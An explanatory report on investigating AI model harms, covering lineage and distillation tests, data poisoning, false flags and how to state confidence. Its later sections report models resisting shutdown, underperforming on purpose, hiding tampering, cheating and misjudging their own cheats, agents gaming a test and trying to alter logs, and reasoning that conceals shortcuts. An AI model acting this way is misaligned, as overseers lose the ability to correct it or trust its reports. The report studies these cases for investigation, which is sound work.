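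Rare knowledge shared by two models can be evidence of a common origin, much like the misspelling "Solsbury" in the Russian influence operation. In 2024, critics accused a project called Llama3-V of copying another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. They tested, among other things, how well Llama3-V matched rare oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing, to modern characters. Few developers would have had training data for this task. Similar style is far less useful as evidence. Zhang and Goldstein cite research in which models of different origin gave nearly identical answers to many open-ended prompts.

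A different tokenizer doesn't rule out common ancestry. Zhang and Goldstein gave a small Qwen model a new tokenizer and trained it further. Their test failed to detect the relationship to the original model after 1.6 billion tokens, while the model was still learning its new vocabulary, but detected it after 3.3 billion.

A model trained on many ChatGPT transcripts may both write like ChatGPT and identify itself as ChatGPT, so those two similarities count as one piece of evidence.

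### A test of lineage from weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test whose null hypothesis is that two models began from independent random weights. The test relies on the order of the hidden units, the small calculating elements in each layer. This order is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with their connections leaves the model's output unchanged. Unit 500 in one model is therefore no more likely to resemble unit 500 in an independently started model than any other unit in that layer. If a developer built one model from the other, the two units will usually still be alike.

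The test has four steps:

1. Within each layer, it compares every unit in the first model with every unit in the second.
2. It pairs the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. It calculates a rank correlation, which shows how far the paired units occupy the same positions in both models.
4. It converts the correlation into a p-value, the probability of a match at least this good if the null hypothesis is true, and combines the p-values from all the layers.

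If the models are independent, every possible pairing of their hidden units is equally probable, so the p-value is exact. With ten units, the chance that all ten line up in order is 1 in 3,628,800, and real layers have thousands of units. An analyst who reports a match only when the p-value is below 0.001 will wrongly report one for one independent pair of models in a thousand, whatever data the models were trained on. This guarantee requires only that the training method treats all hidden units alike, which standard methods do.

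Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models that share the design of Meta's Llama 7B. For each of the 69 related pairs, the p-value was too small for the software to represent. One of the related models, Llemma, descends from Llama 2 but had another 750 billion tokens of training. To check for false alarms, the researchers also trained two models on the same data by the same method, changing only the random start and the order of the data. Comparing their weights at four checkpoints gave p-values between 0.64 and 0.82, so the test correctly found no evidence of a common origin.

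Someone who wants to hide a model's ancestry can shuffle its hidden units, which defeats this test without changing the model's behaviour. Zhu and colleagues therefore made a second version. In many models, two sets of weights feed each hidden unit, and a shuffle must move both together to preserve the model's behaviour. The second version pairs one model's units with the other's twice, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the two pairings agree. It offers no exact guarantee, but on the 141 independent model pairs its results were spread about as evenly as true p-values would be. It still detected the relationship after the researchers replaced the hidden units in any one layer and trained the new ones from scratch.

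Adding noise to a model's weights does little to hide its origin. When Zhang and Goldstein added enough noise to bring two models' scores on a multiple-choice exam down almost to chance, their own test still matched the models to the originals.

A match shows that two models share weights, but not which came first or whether the developer had permission to copy. The test also cannot detect distillation, because a model that learns from another's outputs starts from its own random weights.

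### A test of lineage from outputs

When the suspect model's weights are private, a developer can use the method in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Language models retain traces of the order of their training data because they memorize recent examples slightly better than early ones.

The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the developer's training run. The developer takes a random sample of its training examples and queries the suspect model to estimate the probability it assigns to each one. The developer then correlates those probabilities with the examples' positions in the training run. Developers normally shuffle their data at random, so an independent model should not systematically assign higher probabilities to later examples, even if it learned from exactly the same documents. The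 p-value for this correlation is therefore valid whatever the data contain.

Simply comparing two models' answers offers no such protection. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, the outputs of CodeLlama, which Meta built from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2's than the outputs of two independently trained models did.

The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many queries. Reaching a p-value of 10⁻⁸ takes about 3,000 examples if the correlation is 0.1, but more than 300,000 if it is 0.01. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 models that other people had fine-tuned from the open models Pythia and OLMo, and reached roughly that p-value or lower for all but six. In the three weakest Pythia results, fine-tuning had also made the model much worse at predicting its original training data. Someone who copied a model could perhaps evade the test with such fine-tuning,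 but it would damage the model.

The test also found an error in the documentation for one widely used Pythia model. The model is documented as trained on a dataset without duplicates, but its outputs matched the training order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

Only someone who knows the order of the training data can run the test. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose part of that order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders could check an accusation. They also tried two methods of identifying a model from its text alone. The one that needs less computation requires several hundred thousand tokens. The other can work with a few hundred, but it requires retraining copies of the original model, and its results on a model with 7 billion weights were erratic. A few suspicious answers saved by a customer would rarely be enough to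 identify the model.

A positive result may not prove that anyone copied weights. A distilled model also depends on its teacher's training run, so in principle it could test positive too. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested only models built from the original weights.

### Searching for an unknown relative

Both tests are for investigators who already suspect a particular pair of models. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, a free tool described in Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), can also search for a model's relatives. SecurityWeek reports that it can compare two models or check one model against a database of fingerprints, which are compact summaries of a model's distinctive features. Cisco says the kit first compares the models' basic design, then examines the weights if that is inconclusive. It combines the results into a single score.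 Investigators should also check the separate results, because a shared tokenizer is much weaker evidence than matching weights.

Searching a database of models creates more chances for a false match than comparing a single pair. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool produced no false matches in 107 comparisons of unrelated models, but its true false-match rate could still be nearly 3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a search through the tool's 37 reference models would produce about one false match on average. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that controls the error rate of the whole search and returns a set of possible relatives instead of a single model. When two of 50 candidates were true relatives, the set contained both 96% of the time and had 2.1 members on average.

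Searches can also use outputs alone. In *Witness Overlap* (2026), one such method found 146 of 160 parent–child pairs and wrongly matched one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

Some similarity scores are much less reliable. *FNF* (2026) reports that CKA, a common way of comparing activations, gives high scores even to clearly unrelated models. *SELF* (2025) shows that an accuser can make another fingerprint, HuRef, falsely match Qwen1.5-7B and Llama2-7B by feeding in specially chosen tokens, without changing either model. An accuser should therefore publish the inputs as well as the score.

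### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On 4 July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), calculated how widely the numbers varied in each of four tables of weights per layer. Plotting these figures from the first layer to the last gives four curves per model. The correlations between Pangu's curves and Qwen's were 0.87, 0.93, 0.94 and 0.97, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

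Yoon and colleagues concluded that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, meaning it had copied Qwen's weights into a larger model of a different design and continued training. As evidence, they showed that an openly upcycled Qwen model had kept its parent's pattern.

The evidence justifies suspicion but is weaker than it looks. Twelve models give only 66 pairs, and models within the Qwen family scored anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, so similar training methods might account for much of a high score. Yoon and colleagues also calculated p-values, but an ordinary p-value for a correlation tests the null hypothesis that two curves are unrelated. Curves from independently trained models are often related, as the scores of 0.3 to 0.7 show, so rejecting that hypothesis doesn't establish common ancestry. The null hypothesis used by Zhu and colleagues concerns ancestry directly.

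Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied the next day that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", as Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied* (2025) reported. Zhang (2025) also describes evidence from Huawei's published code, where a line credited the copyright to Alibaba's Qwen team. Huawei said it had used open-source code according to the usual standards, as Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reported. The line is good evidence that Huawei reused code, but it provides little evidence about the origin of the weights, because a developer can run new weights on borrowed code.

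The dispute was never clearly resolved. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy. Anonymous posts, apparently from inside Huawei, later alleged that the company had taken competitors' models and trained them further. DigiTimes reported in March 2026 that the resignation of the lab's director had revived the controversy, but the resignation could have many causes and is not evidence of copying. Zhang and Goldstein still list Pangu's origin as unclear. Because Huawei published the weights, outsiders can run better tests, provided the tests work across different designs and tokenizers.

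### Anthropic's distillation accusation

Distillation leaves no match in the weights, so investigators need evidence about the people who collected the outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The average is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which one busy customer could produce. Anthropic had to group the accounts to see the pattern, much as intrusion analysts build an activity cluster.

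| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic cited |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure indicators, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

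Anthropic stated "high confidence" in all three attributions. It also cited matching IP addresses and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors.

The metadata is the most important evidence. Anthropic says the companies bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Shared payments and synchronised traffic might therefore identify only the reseller. Metadata that points to a particular researcher would link the traffic to the reseller's customer, but Anthropic doesn't say what the metadata contained or how many accounts it covered. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. This fits an effort to copy the latest abilities, though ordinary customers also switch to new models.

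The evidence meets the rule of two categories, but most of it comes from Anthropic's own systems. The post contains no logs that an outsider could check and no response from the accused companies. Anthropic also has a stake in the conclusion, because it competes with these companies and uses the post to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China.

Lichtenberg (2026) reported the accusation for Fortune as part of a long debate over the line between fraud and standard industry practice. Anthropic calls distillation a common and legitimate method, but complains of false accounts, broken terms of service and access from a country where it doesn't sell Claude. The false accounts are good evidence of deliberate concealment, although the resellers may have created them. The traffic is evidence that someone collected Claude's answers, but not of how much those answers changed any finished model.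 DeepSeek's alleged share was only about 1% of the exchanges.

### Using lineage to investigate sabotage

Suppose coding models from two companies both switch off a security check when given a file with the same odd name. A test of their weights shows that both descend from a public base model released in March. Investigators then give the base model a file with that name. If the base model also switches off the check, someone probably introduced the behaviour before March, and investigators can turn to the base model's training data, staff and logs. If the base model behaves normally, investigators should look for something else that both companies used after March, such as a data supplier. They should also compare file hashes, because both companies may have downloaded a doctored copy of the base model from someone other than its developer.

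Shared ancestry is weaker evidence that the tampering happened in the base model when that model is popular. Suppose 30% of all coding models descend from one base, including the first affected model. A second affected model has a 30% chance of descending from it even if the tampering happened elsewhere, so shared ancestry is only about three times as likely if the base was the source as if it wasn't. If just 1% of models descended from that base, shared ancestry would be 100 times as likely.

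Investigators also need to know which model descends from the other, since tampering passes only from parent to child. Zhang and Goldstein's method can't show this, and release dates can mislead if the real ancestor is a private model. If a model was merged from several parents, any of them could be the source of the tampering. For one model with three parents, Bin Adil and Aamir recovered the published proportions of 36%, 34% and 30% to within about one percentage point, but their method needs a list of candidate parents. A negative result from a weight test doesn't rule out a suspected teacher model either, since subliminal learning can pass on a trait through outputs that look harmless.

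Proof that two models share an ancestor does not show that the same culprit is responsible for both cases. The two companies in the example may both be victims, and so may the base model's developer if an outsider poisoned its data. Two unrelated attackers could also tamper with different descendants of the same base model because so many people use it. To connect the attackers, investigators would need evidence about the people involved, such as the accounts, payments and metadata that Anthropic cited.

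## Was it deliberate, and could the evidence have been planted?

A harmful act is deliberate in the full sense only if someone chose to do it and wanted its effect. An engineer who skipped a review to meet a deadline chose to skip it, but didn't want the model to write unsafe code. Investigators can seldom observe what a person wanted, so they infer it from evidence that usually has an innocent explanation too. An attacker can also plant such evidence to frame someone else.

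### Signs of design and their innocent counterparts

A narrow trigger with no ordinary use suggests design, but narrowness alone is weak evidence because ordinary training can also produce it. OpenAI's own rewards, for example, tied the goblin habit mostly to one chatbot personality. It is more useful to test how sharply the behaviour stops when the trigger is changed slightly. A model that learned to write unsafe queries from sloppy code would probably also write some for libraries with similar names. An attacker who wants a precise trigger may have to add near misses with normal answers to the training data, so that the model learns when not to react. If the file with the 300 bad examples also contained 300 safe ones, for invented libraries whose names differed from the payments firm's by a letter or two, that would suggest intent, since a careless contractor would have had no reason to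 write them.

Evidence that someone benefited from a fault is weaker, because almost every fault benefits somebody. A security flaw helps any criminal who finds it, and a rival company gains from any failure. Investigators learn more by asking whether anyone acted as if they knew about the fault before it became public. An intruder who attacked the payments firm's new code on the day it went live, and got the query right on the first attempt, may well have known about the flaw beforehand. But criminals run automatic scanners that try common database attacks on every new site, so investigators should check whether the same intruder tried other companies.

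The timing of any concealment matters most. Someone who disguised a file's origin before anybody had noticed the fault was expecting trouble, while someone who deleted messages afterwards may only have been hiding carelessness. What looks like concealment may also be routine. Engineers switch off filters that slow down a job, cleaning software strips authors' names from files, and many companies delete old logs on a schedule.

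An unapproved change to the data, the code or the system prompt is often the best of these signs, and a developer can measure how often honest staff make one. Suppose 60% of malicious changes lack the required approval. If 2% of honest changes also lack it, a missing approval is 30 times as likely for a malicious change as for an honest one, but if 20% do, it is only three times as likely. Even at 2%, a company that makes 5,000 changes a month would have about 100 honest ones without approval.

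Finding none of these signs doesn't prove that the problem was accidental. Jia Tan had permission to change XZ Utils, so a search for unauthorised edits would have missed that backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne imagine an attack in 2028 in which Chinese intelligence officers poison a coding model so that it adds bugs only to American software. The officers keep the bugs rare enough to stay within the normal range for AI-written code, and the developer takes nine months to notice.

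### Access logs and insiders

A log records what an account did, but investigators have to work out who was using the account. They can compare the login with other records, such as building entries, the computer's serial number and the staff calendar. In the payments firm's case, the attacker used an engineer's password, and investigators cleared her because the calendar showed she was on leave. If she had been at her desk that night, she would have been the obvious suspect.

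The attacker's knowledge can help investigators tell an insider from an outsider. Whoever added the 300 examples also switched off the one filter that would have caught them. An outsider would normally have to explore the system first, by opening configuration files and running test uploads. If the logs for the previous weeks show no such exploration, the attacker probably worked there or had help from someone who did. Investigators should search the logs of every account, since an outsider may have explored with one stolen password and acted with another.

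All of this assumes that nobody has edited the logs. A common way to expose tampering is to include in each new entry a hash of the one before it, so anyone who changes or deletes an old entry has to recompute every later hash. If the developer sends the latest hash to an outside organisation every hour, the recomputed hashes won't match the outside copy. This protects an entry after the system has written it, but it can't show whether the account's owner was the person who logged in.

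AI agents may also try to alter the logs. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research into about 1,200 agents involved in a hacking incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The agents found a way to cheat on a test called ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs.

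The inquiry also shows how much outside investigators depend on the developer. According to METR (2026), the investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's premises. They returned once to clear up questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and again because the transcripts were incomplete. OpenAI cooperated and supplied a fuller set. A developer with something to hide could also leave out records. A chained log would help here too, because a missing entry breaks the chain.

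### How far is the developer responsible?

Even when an individual planted the examples, the developer may share the blame. Similarly, a government may share the blame for attacks by hackers on its territory, and the cyber-policy scholar Jason Healey devised a ten-grade scale of state responsibility. The scale runs from states that forbid attacks and help to stop them to states whose own staff carry them out. Healey argues that policymakers may need to know whom to hold responsible more than who launched a particular attack. Smith and colleagues apply the scale to influence operations and set out the evidence each grade requires.

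The table adapts part of the scale to an AI developer. This adaptation is original to this report, and nobody has tested it on a case.

| Grade | What the developer did | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Banned the harm, ran reasonable controls and helped to stop it | Dated rules, proof that the controls were running, prompt cooperation |
| Prohibited but inadequately prevented | Banned the harm but lacked the means to stop it | Audit findings, known gaps in security, filters that never worked |
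| Ignored | Knew about the harm and did nothing | A dated warning that reached someone with authority, and no action afterwards |
| Encouraged | Approved of the harm or rewarded it, without organising it | Messages of approval, bonuses, repeated exemptions from review |
| Ordered | Told staff or a contractor to cause it | Instructions, payments or testimony that match the changes made |
| Rogue employee | Employed someone who caused it without approval | Proof of that person's act, and evidence that managers neither knew nor approved |

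A developer's grade can change without anyone planting anything. If the payments firm complained on 3 March and the developer did nothing until June, the harm after 3 March belongs under "ignored", even if the original fault was an accident.

The rogue grade is the hardest to support, because investigators have to show that nobody approved the act. Smith and colleagues expect that evidence to come mostly from private records. In a company, the managers under suspicion may control those records. xAI attributed Grok's "white genocide" incident to an unauthorised edit to the system prompt, which would put it at this grade. A published change log could confirm who made the edit and when, but not whether a manager had privately approved it.

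Evidence for the middle grades is often circumstantial. One of Smith and colleagues' criteria is whether an operation's messages change when the government's do. Investigators could look for the same pattern in a politically slanted model. If its answers changed to match a new government line within days, without retraining, someone probably edited the system prompt or a filter. If they changed only after the next training run, the model might just have learned from newer articles.

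### The model as a suspect

A model might also cause harm to pursue a goal of its own. Aditya and Gerson's *Why did my model do that?* gives the example of a coding agent that puts a bug in the software meant to monitor it. The agent may be scheming or confused, and a developer would need to respond very differently in each case. Unlike with a human suspect, investigators can put the model back in the same situation a thousand times, change one detail, and count how often it does the same thing.

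Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a 2025 study by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, investigated a case of apparent self-preservation. The research group Palisade had given models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown script. They might have been trying to survive, or to finish the problems without knowing which instruction took priority.

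Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran each version of the test 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's very next step was to ask for the next problem, which would trigger the shutdown.

| Version of the test | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
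| The same, plus a warning that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has finished the problems | 100% |

Confusion about priorities explains all five results. A strong wish to survive would predict resistance in the last two, especially when the model faced being wiped. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the clarified instructions.

There are two main reservations. Gemini often suspected that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle, so it might behave differently if it believed the threat was real. A commenter on the study also objected that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is exactly the danger, because shutdown interferes with almost any goal. On this view, the clear instruction outweighed the model's reason to resist but didn't remove it. That is a good objection to using the study to predict how future models will behave.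 It matters less to an investigator asking why one model did one thing, since both sides agree that the unfinished task explains much of the resistance.

The result doesn't carry over to every model. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, finds large differences between thirteen models across more than 100,000 trials. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that Grok 4 still avoided shutdown 67% of the time after Palisade clarified the instruction, and 2% of the time when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. Wording accounts for some of this. In their own test, Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than theirs.

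Aditya and Gerson show how easily an investigator could mistake a model's misunderstanding of what the user wants for self-preservation. They gave DeepSeek-R1 a maths test with a document warning that a model scoring above 50% would have its abilities removed instead of being released. R1 deliberately did badly in 60.5% of runs, and still did so in 34.9% after the researchers added a sentence saying that they wanted to measure its maximum ability. In its written reasoning, R1 often noticed the new sentence but still took the document as a hint to do badly. When the researchers made it clearer that the user didn't want this, the rate fell to 4.2%. For o3, it fell from 31.6% to zero, although the researchers are less sure of the reason because they couldn't read o3's full reasoning.

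In another test, R1 found a note in which an earlier copy of itself admitted to making an evaluation too easy because the developer planned to use the model in weapons. Asked later whether anything suspicious had happened, R1 hid the tampering 46.9% of the time, compared with 7.4% when the note came from a human employee. Other models' rates changed much less. Aditya and Gerson tentatively conclude that R1 hid the tampering to stay consistent with what it believed it had already done. If that is right, investigators shouldn't rely on one copy of a model to report what another copy did.

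Self-interest can also show up when a model's role in a decision changes. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a test in which a model decides whether to replace an AI system with a newer one. The model is the current system in one version and the proposed replacement in the other. If it invents switching costs in the first role and dismisses the same costs in the second, it is probably favouring itself.

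### Written reasoning as testimony

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning may be candid, incomplete or written with a reader in mind. It is a good source of hypotheses for investigators, as R1's maths test shows, but the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that most influenced its actions.

Aditya and Gerson asked the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 to improve a fundraising email for a company whose main client was spying on an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning for investors. When it had to justify these edits, it mentioned protecting investors 97% of the time and human rights 72% of the time. But the ethical problem had a larger effect on the edits than the risk to investors did. Removing the ethical problem from the company's documents cut the share of runs with a warning to 35%, while removing the risk to investors cut it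 only to about 55%.

Models can also be poor judges of their own conduct. In a guessing game, a related model, Kimi K2 Thinking, often cheated by opening the file that contained the answer. Asked afterwards whether its solution was legitimate, it said yes in 16 of 20 cases. When the researchers showed the model the same conduct in a separate conversation, without attributing it to the model, it never called the solution legitimate. An investigator who wants a model's opinion of a suspicious act should therefore show the model the transcript without saying who produced it.

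Researchers can test whether a line of reasoning affected what the model did. For the tampered evaluation, Aditya and Gerson regenerated R1's reasoning and rejected every sentence about the earlier copy's identity. R1 then hid the tampering 33.0% of the time instead of 46.9%, so those sentences contributed to the deception but didn't account for most of it.

Training can make this testimony less reliable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the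 penalty on reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.

These figures show how much an investigator can infer when a model's reasoning doesn't mention a shortcut. Suppose a model never mentions a shortcut it didn't take. At the start of the run, the model was about nine times as likely to mention no shortcut when it had worked honestly as when it had cheated (1 ÷ 0.112). By the end, it was less than three times as likely (1 ÷ 0.364). An admission lost much less of its value as evidence, because the penalty gave the model no reason to invent one. Investigators should therefore ask the developer whether any part of training rewarded or penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning. The developer may not know, because such a penalty can be accidental, as Google's was.

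### Olympic Destroyer

Human attackers can also plant false evidence. They usually do this by borrowing tools and techniques that analysts associate with another group or country, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (2024).

The best-known case began on 9 February 2018, when malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted computer systems during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Security companies soon found similarities to the work of North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups. The most convincing clue pointed to Lazarus, a North Korean group. Microsoft's programming tools add a block of data called the Rich header to the programs they build, which records the versions of the tools used. The header in part of Olympic Destroyer was identical to one in an earlier Lazarus program.

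Researchers at Kaspersky then compared the header with the rest of the program. The header listed tools from the 1990s, but the program contained components from a 2010 version of those tools. Somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program. A Rich header has no effect on how a program runs, so the only plausible reason to copy it was to mislead analysts.

The forgery showed that someone wanted North Korea to take the blame, but not who. The attackers had forged a detail that they expected analysts to check, but they had been less careful with their servers. Michael Matonis, an analyst at FireEye, examined the infected documents that the attackers had emailed to Olympic targets. He followed the servers behind these and similar documents to a web domain that the FBI had linked to the 2016 intrusions into American state election systems. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian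 military intelligence officers over a series of attacks that included Olympic Destroyer.

It is hard to know how often such tricks succeed, because analysts seldom learn who was responsible. *Cyber-Deception and Attribution in Capture-the-Flag Exercises* (Nunes, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2015) used records from a hacking contest, which showed who had launched each attack. Deceptive attacks made up most of those that the study's software attributed to the wrong culprit. Real attackers may use deception less often than contestants do, but the result suggests that methods which match an attack to past behaviour are easy to fool.

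A false flag can also succeed without convincing the experts. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, argues that attackers may be trying to weaken public confidence in attribution to make it harder for governments to respond. Someone who tampered with a model could get the same benefit by planting a few contradictory clues.

### What could a forger plant in a model?

Many of the traces in a poisoned dataset are text, which is very easy to fake. The table ranks some traces roughly by how hard they are to forge, based on judgement rather than measurement.

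| Trace | What a forger would need |
|---|---|
| Foreign-language comments, false dates or a borrowed username in the poisoned files | A few minutes |
| A trigger phrase associated with a country or group | A different choice of words |
| A model's statement about who altered it | Some extra training examples |
| A poisoning method that another group has used | A published description of it |
| Descent from another country's public model | A free download |
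| A contributor's long record of useful work | Years of effort, or a stolen account |
| Descent from a company's private model | Stolen weights |
| Matching records at a hosting company and a payment company | False identities that satisfy both, or access to both companies' systems |

The possibility of forgery limits how strong any trace can be as evidence. Suppose a group leaves a certain formatting error in half of its poisoned files, and other attackers make the same error by chance only once in 1,000 cases. Finding the error would multiply the odds that this group was responsible, rather than another attacker, by 500 (0.5 ÷ 0.001). But if 5% of other attackers would copy the error to frame the group, the multiplier falls to about 10 (0.5 ÷ 0.051). It would be only 10 even if the error never occurred by chance. Once forgery is plausible, the rarity of a trace matters much less than how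 many people had the ability and motive to copy it.

Traces that are hard to fake therefore deserve more weight, because fewer people can produce them. Traces that nobody has noticed also deserve more weight, because a forger can't deliberately copy a detail without knowing about it. A formatting error loses much of its value as evidence once an investigator publishes it, so investigators have good reason to keep some details of a case private. However, the fact that a trace is easy to fake isn't evidence that someone planted it. Russian comments in a poisoned file might come from a Russian, from someone imitating one, or from an honest programmer whose code the attacker copied.

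Investigators can also look for contradictions between traces, as Kaspersky did. A file that supposedly dates from 2023 might call a function that first appeared in a 2025 version of a software library. A set of examples that several volunteers supposedly wrote might repeat the same odd phrases because one language model generated them all. Either discovery would show that the stated origin was false, though it would not identify the forger.

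The original complaint may also be false, and CodeTracer's search of the training data relies on honest reports. A dishonest user could take a flaw from an innocent contributor's file, claim that the model had produced similar code, and let the search lead investigators to that contributor. Investigators should run the reported prompt many times on the same version of the model before they search the data. If the flaw never appears, they should ask the user for the original logs or look for a copy of the conversation in the developer's own records. If it does, they should retrain without the suspect file before accusing whoever wrote it, because a model can learn a common mistake from thousands of other files.

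## How should confidence be stated, and who should announce a finding?

An investigator's conclusion usually goes to people who haven't seen the evidence, such as a chief executive who may withdraw a model or a minister who may accuse another country. They need to know how likely the conclusion is to be true and how good the evidence is. Intelligence agencies report these separately, as likelihood and confidence, but even experienced readers mix them up.

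### Likelihood and confidence

Suppose two investigators each put the chance that someone tampered with a model at 50%. One has spent a month testing the model and searching its training data, and found evidence pointing both ways. The other has read one customer's complaint. Their likelihoods are the same, but the first investigator's confidence should be much higher, because the second might move to 5% or 95% after a day's work.

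American and British intelligence analysts express likelihood in fixed phrases. The American phrases come from Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued for all US intelligence agencies. The British phrases come from the Probability Yardstick in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

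| US phrase | US range | UK phrase | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
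| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The American and British probability scales are not interchangeable. A 42% chance of sabotage is "unlikely" on the American scale but a "realistic possibility" on the British one, which sounds much more alarming.

Confidence usually has three levels. Microsoft takes its definitions from a 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iran's nuclear programme:

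- High confidence means that the information is good, or that the question allows a solid judgement. The judgement can still be wrong.
- Moderate confidence means that the information is credible and plausible, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher rating.
- Low confidence means that the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated, or that analysts have serious doubts about the sources.

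British analysts use the same three levels, but they also consider how rigorously they examined the information and how complex and changeable the subject is. The last criterion matters for AI models because a developer may update a model several times during an investigation. The UK government also requires analysts to state where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how they could reduce it.

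### What happens when the two scales merge

ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, which the US government released in 2024, explains how this rule came about. The 2002 estimate that wrongly concluded Iraq had weapons of mass destruction gave confidence levels without explaining them. Congress then told the agencies to express uncertainty properly. The first version of Directive 203, issued in 2007, required confidence levels but didn't define them, so agencies set their own criteria, and senior officials complained that they couldn't tell what the levels meant. The 2015 version added the rule about separate sentences but still didn't define the levels. Many analysts seem to have settled on "moderate" as a default.

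Likelihood and confidence are different but not fully independent. The paper gives an example of a nonsensical judgement, in which analysts say that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow but that they have low confidence in this. It is nonsensical because weak evidence can't justify near certainty. An investigator can, however, reasonably have high confidence that the chance of sabotage is roughly even.

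Smith and colleagues merge the two ideas in a table that lines up several scales against numbers from 0 to 100. The row for 60 to 79 contains the probability word "likely", a phrase from the Admiralty System and Microsoft's "high confidence". Microsoft's own paper defines its levels by the quality of the information and attaches no numbers to them. The table also lists five levels for Microsoft, including "very high confidence" for 80 and above, although Microsoft has only three.

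Smith and colleagues state high confidence that Russia shaped or coordinated the campaign about Ukrainian corruption. A reader who looked up "high confidence" in their table would conclude that they put their chance of being wrong at 21% to 40%, which is probably not what they meant.

### How readers and analysts get it wrong

Likelihood phrases cause misunderstanding even on their own. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. They measured how much each answer overlapped with the official range. For example, suppose a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, and the official range is 5–20%. The two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, so the overlap is 53%. The average overlap was 32% when readers saw only the words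 and 66% when the official range followed in brackets. A link to a table of definitions helped much less. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* cites a similar experiment on NATO's scale, with 1,202 participants, in which numerical ranges without words also did better than words alone.

Confidence levels are harder to clarify than likelihood phrases. In *Probability and confidence*, Duke (2023) gave participants analysts' judgements about military operations and asked them to estimate probabilities and say whether they would approve each operation. Adding numbers helped them understand the likelihood phrases but not the confidence levels. In a later experiment with 510 people, explaining why the analyst was uncertain made participants' approval match the stated confidence more closely. "Moderate confidence, because every log comes from the developer"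 is therefore much more useful than "moderate confidence" alone.

One word may also be too little to express confidence. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* separates confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much new information might change the judgement. Each of these had its own effect on how national security professionals evaluated high-stakes decisions. The last is particularly useful to a developer, because if a retraining run that finishes in two days could settle the cause, there is a good reason to wait for the result before accusing anyone.

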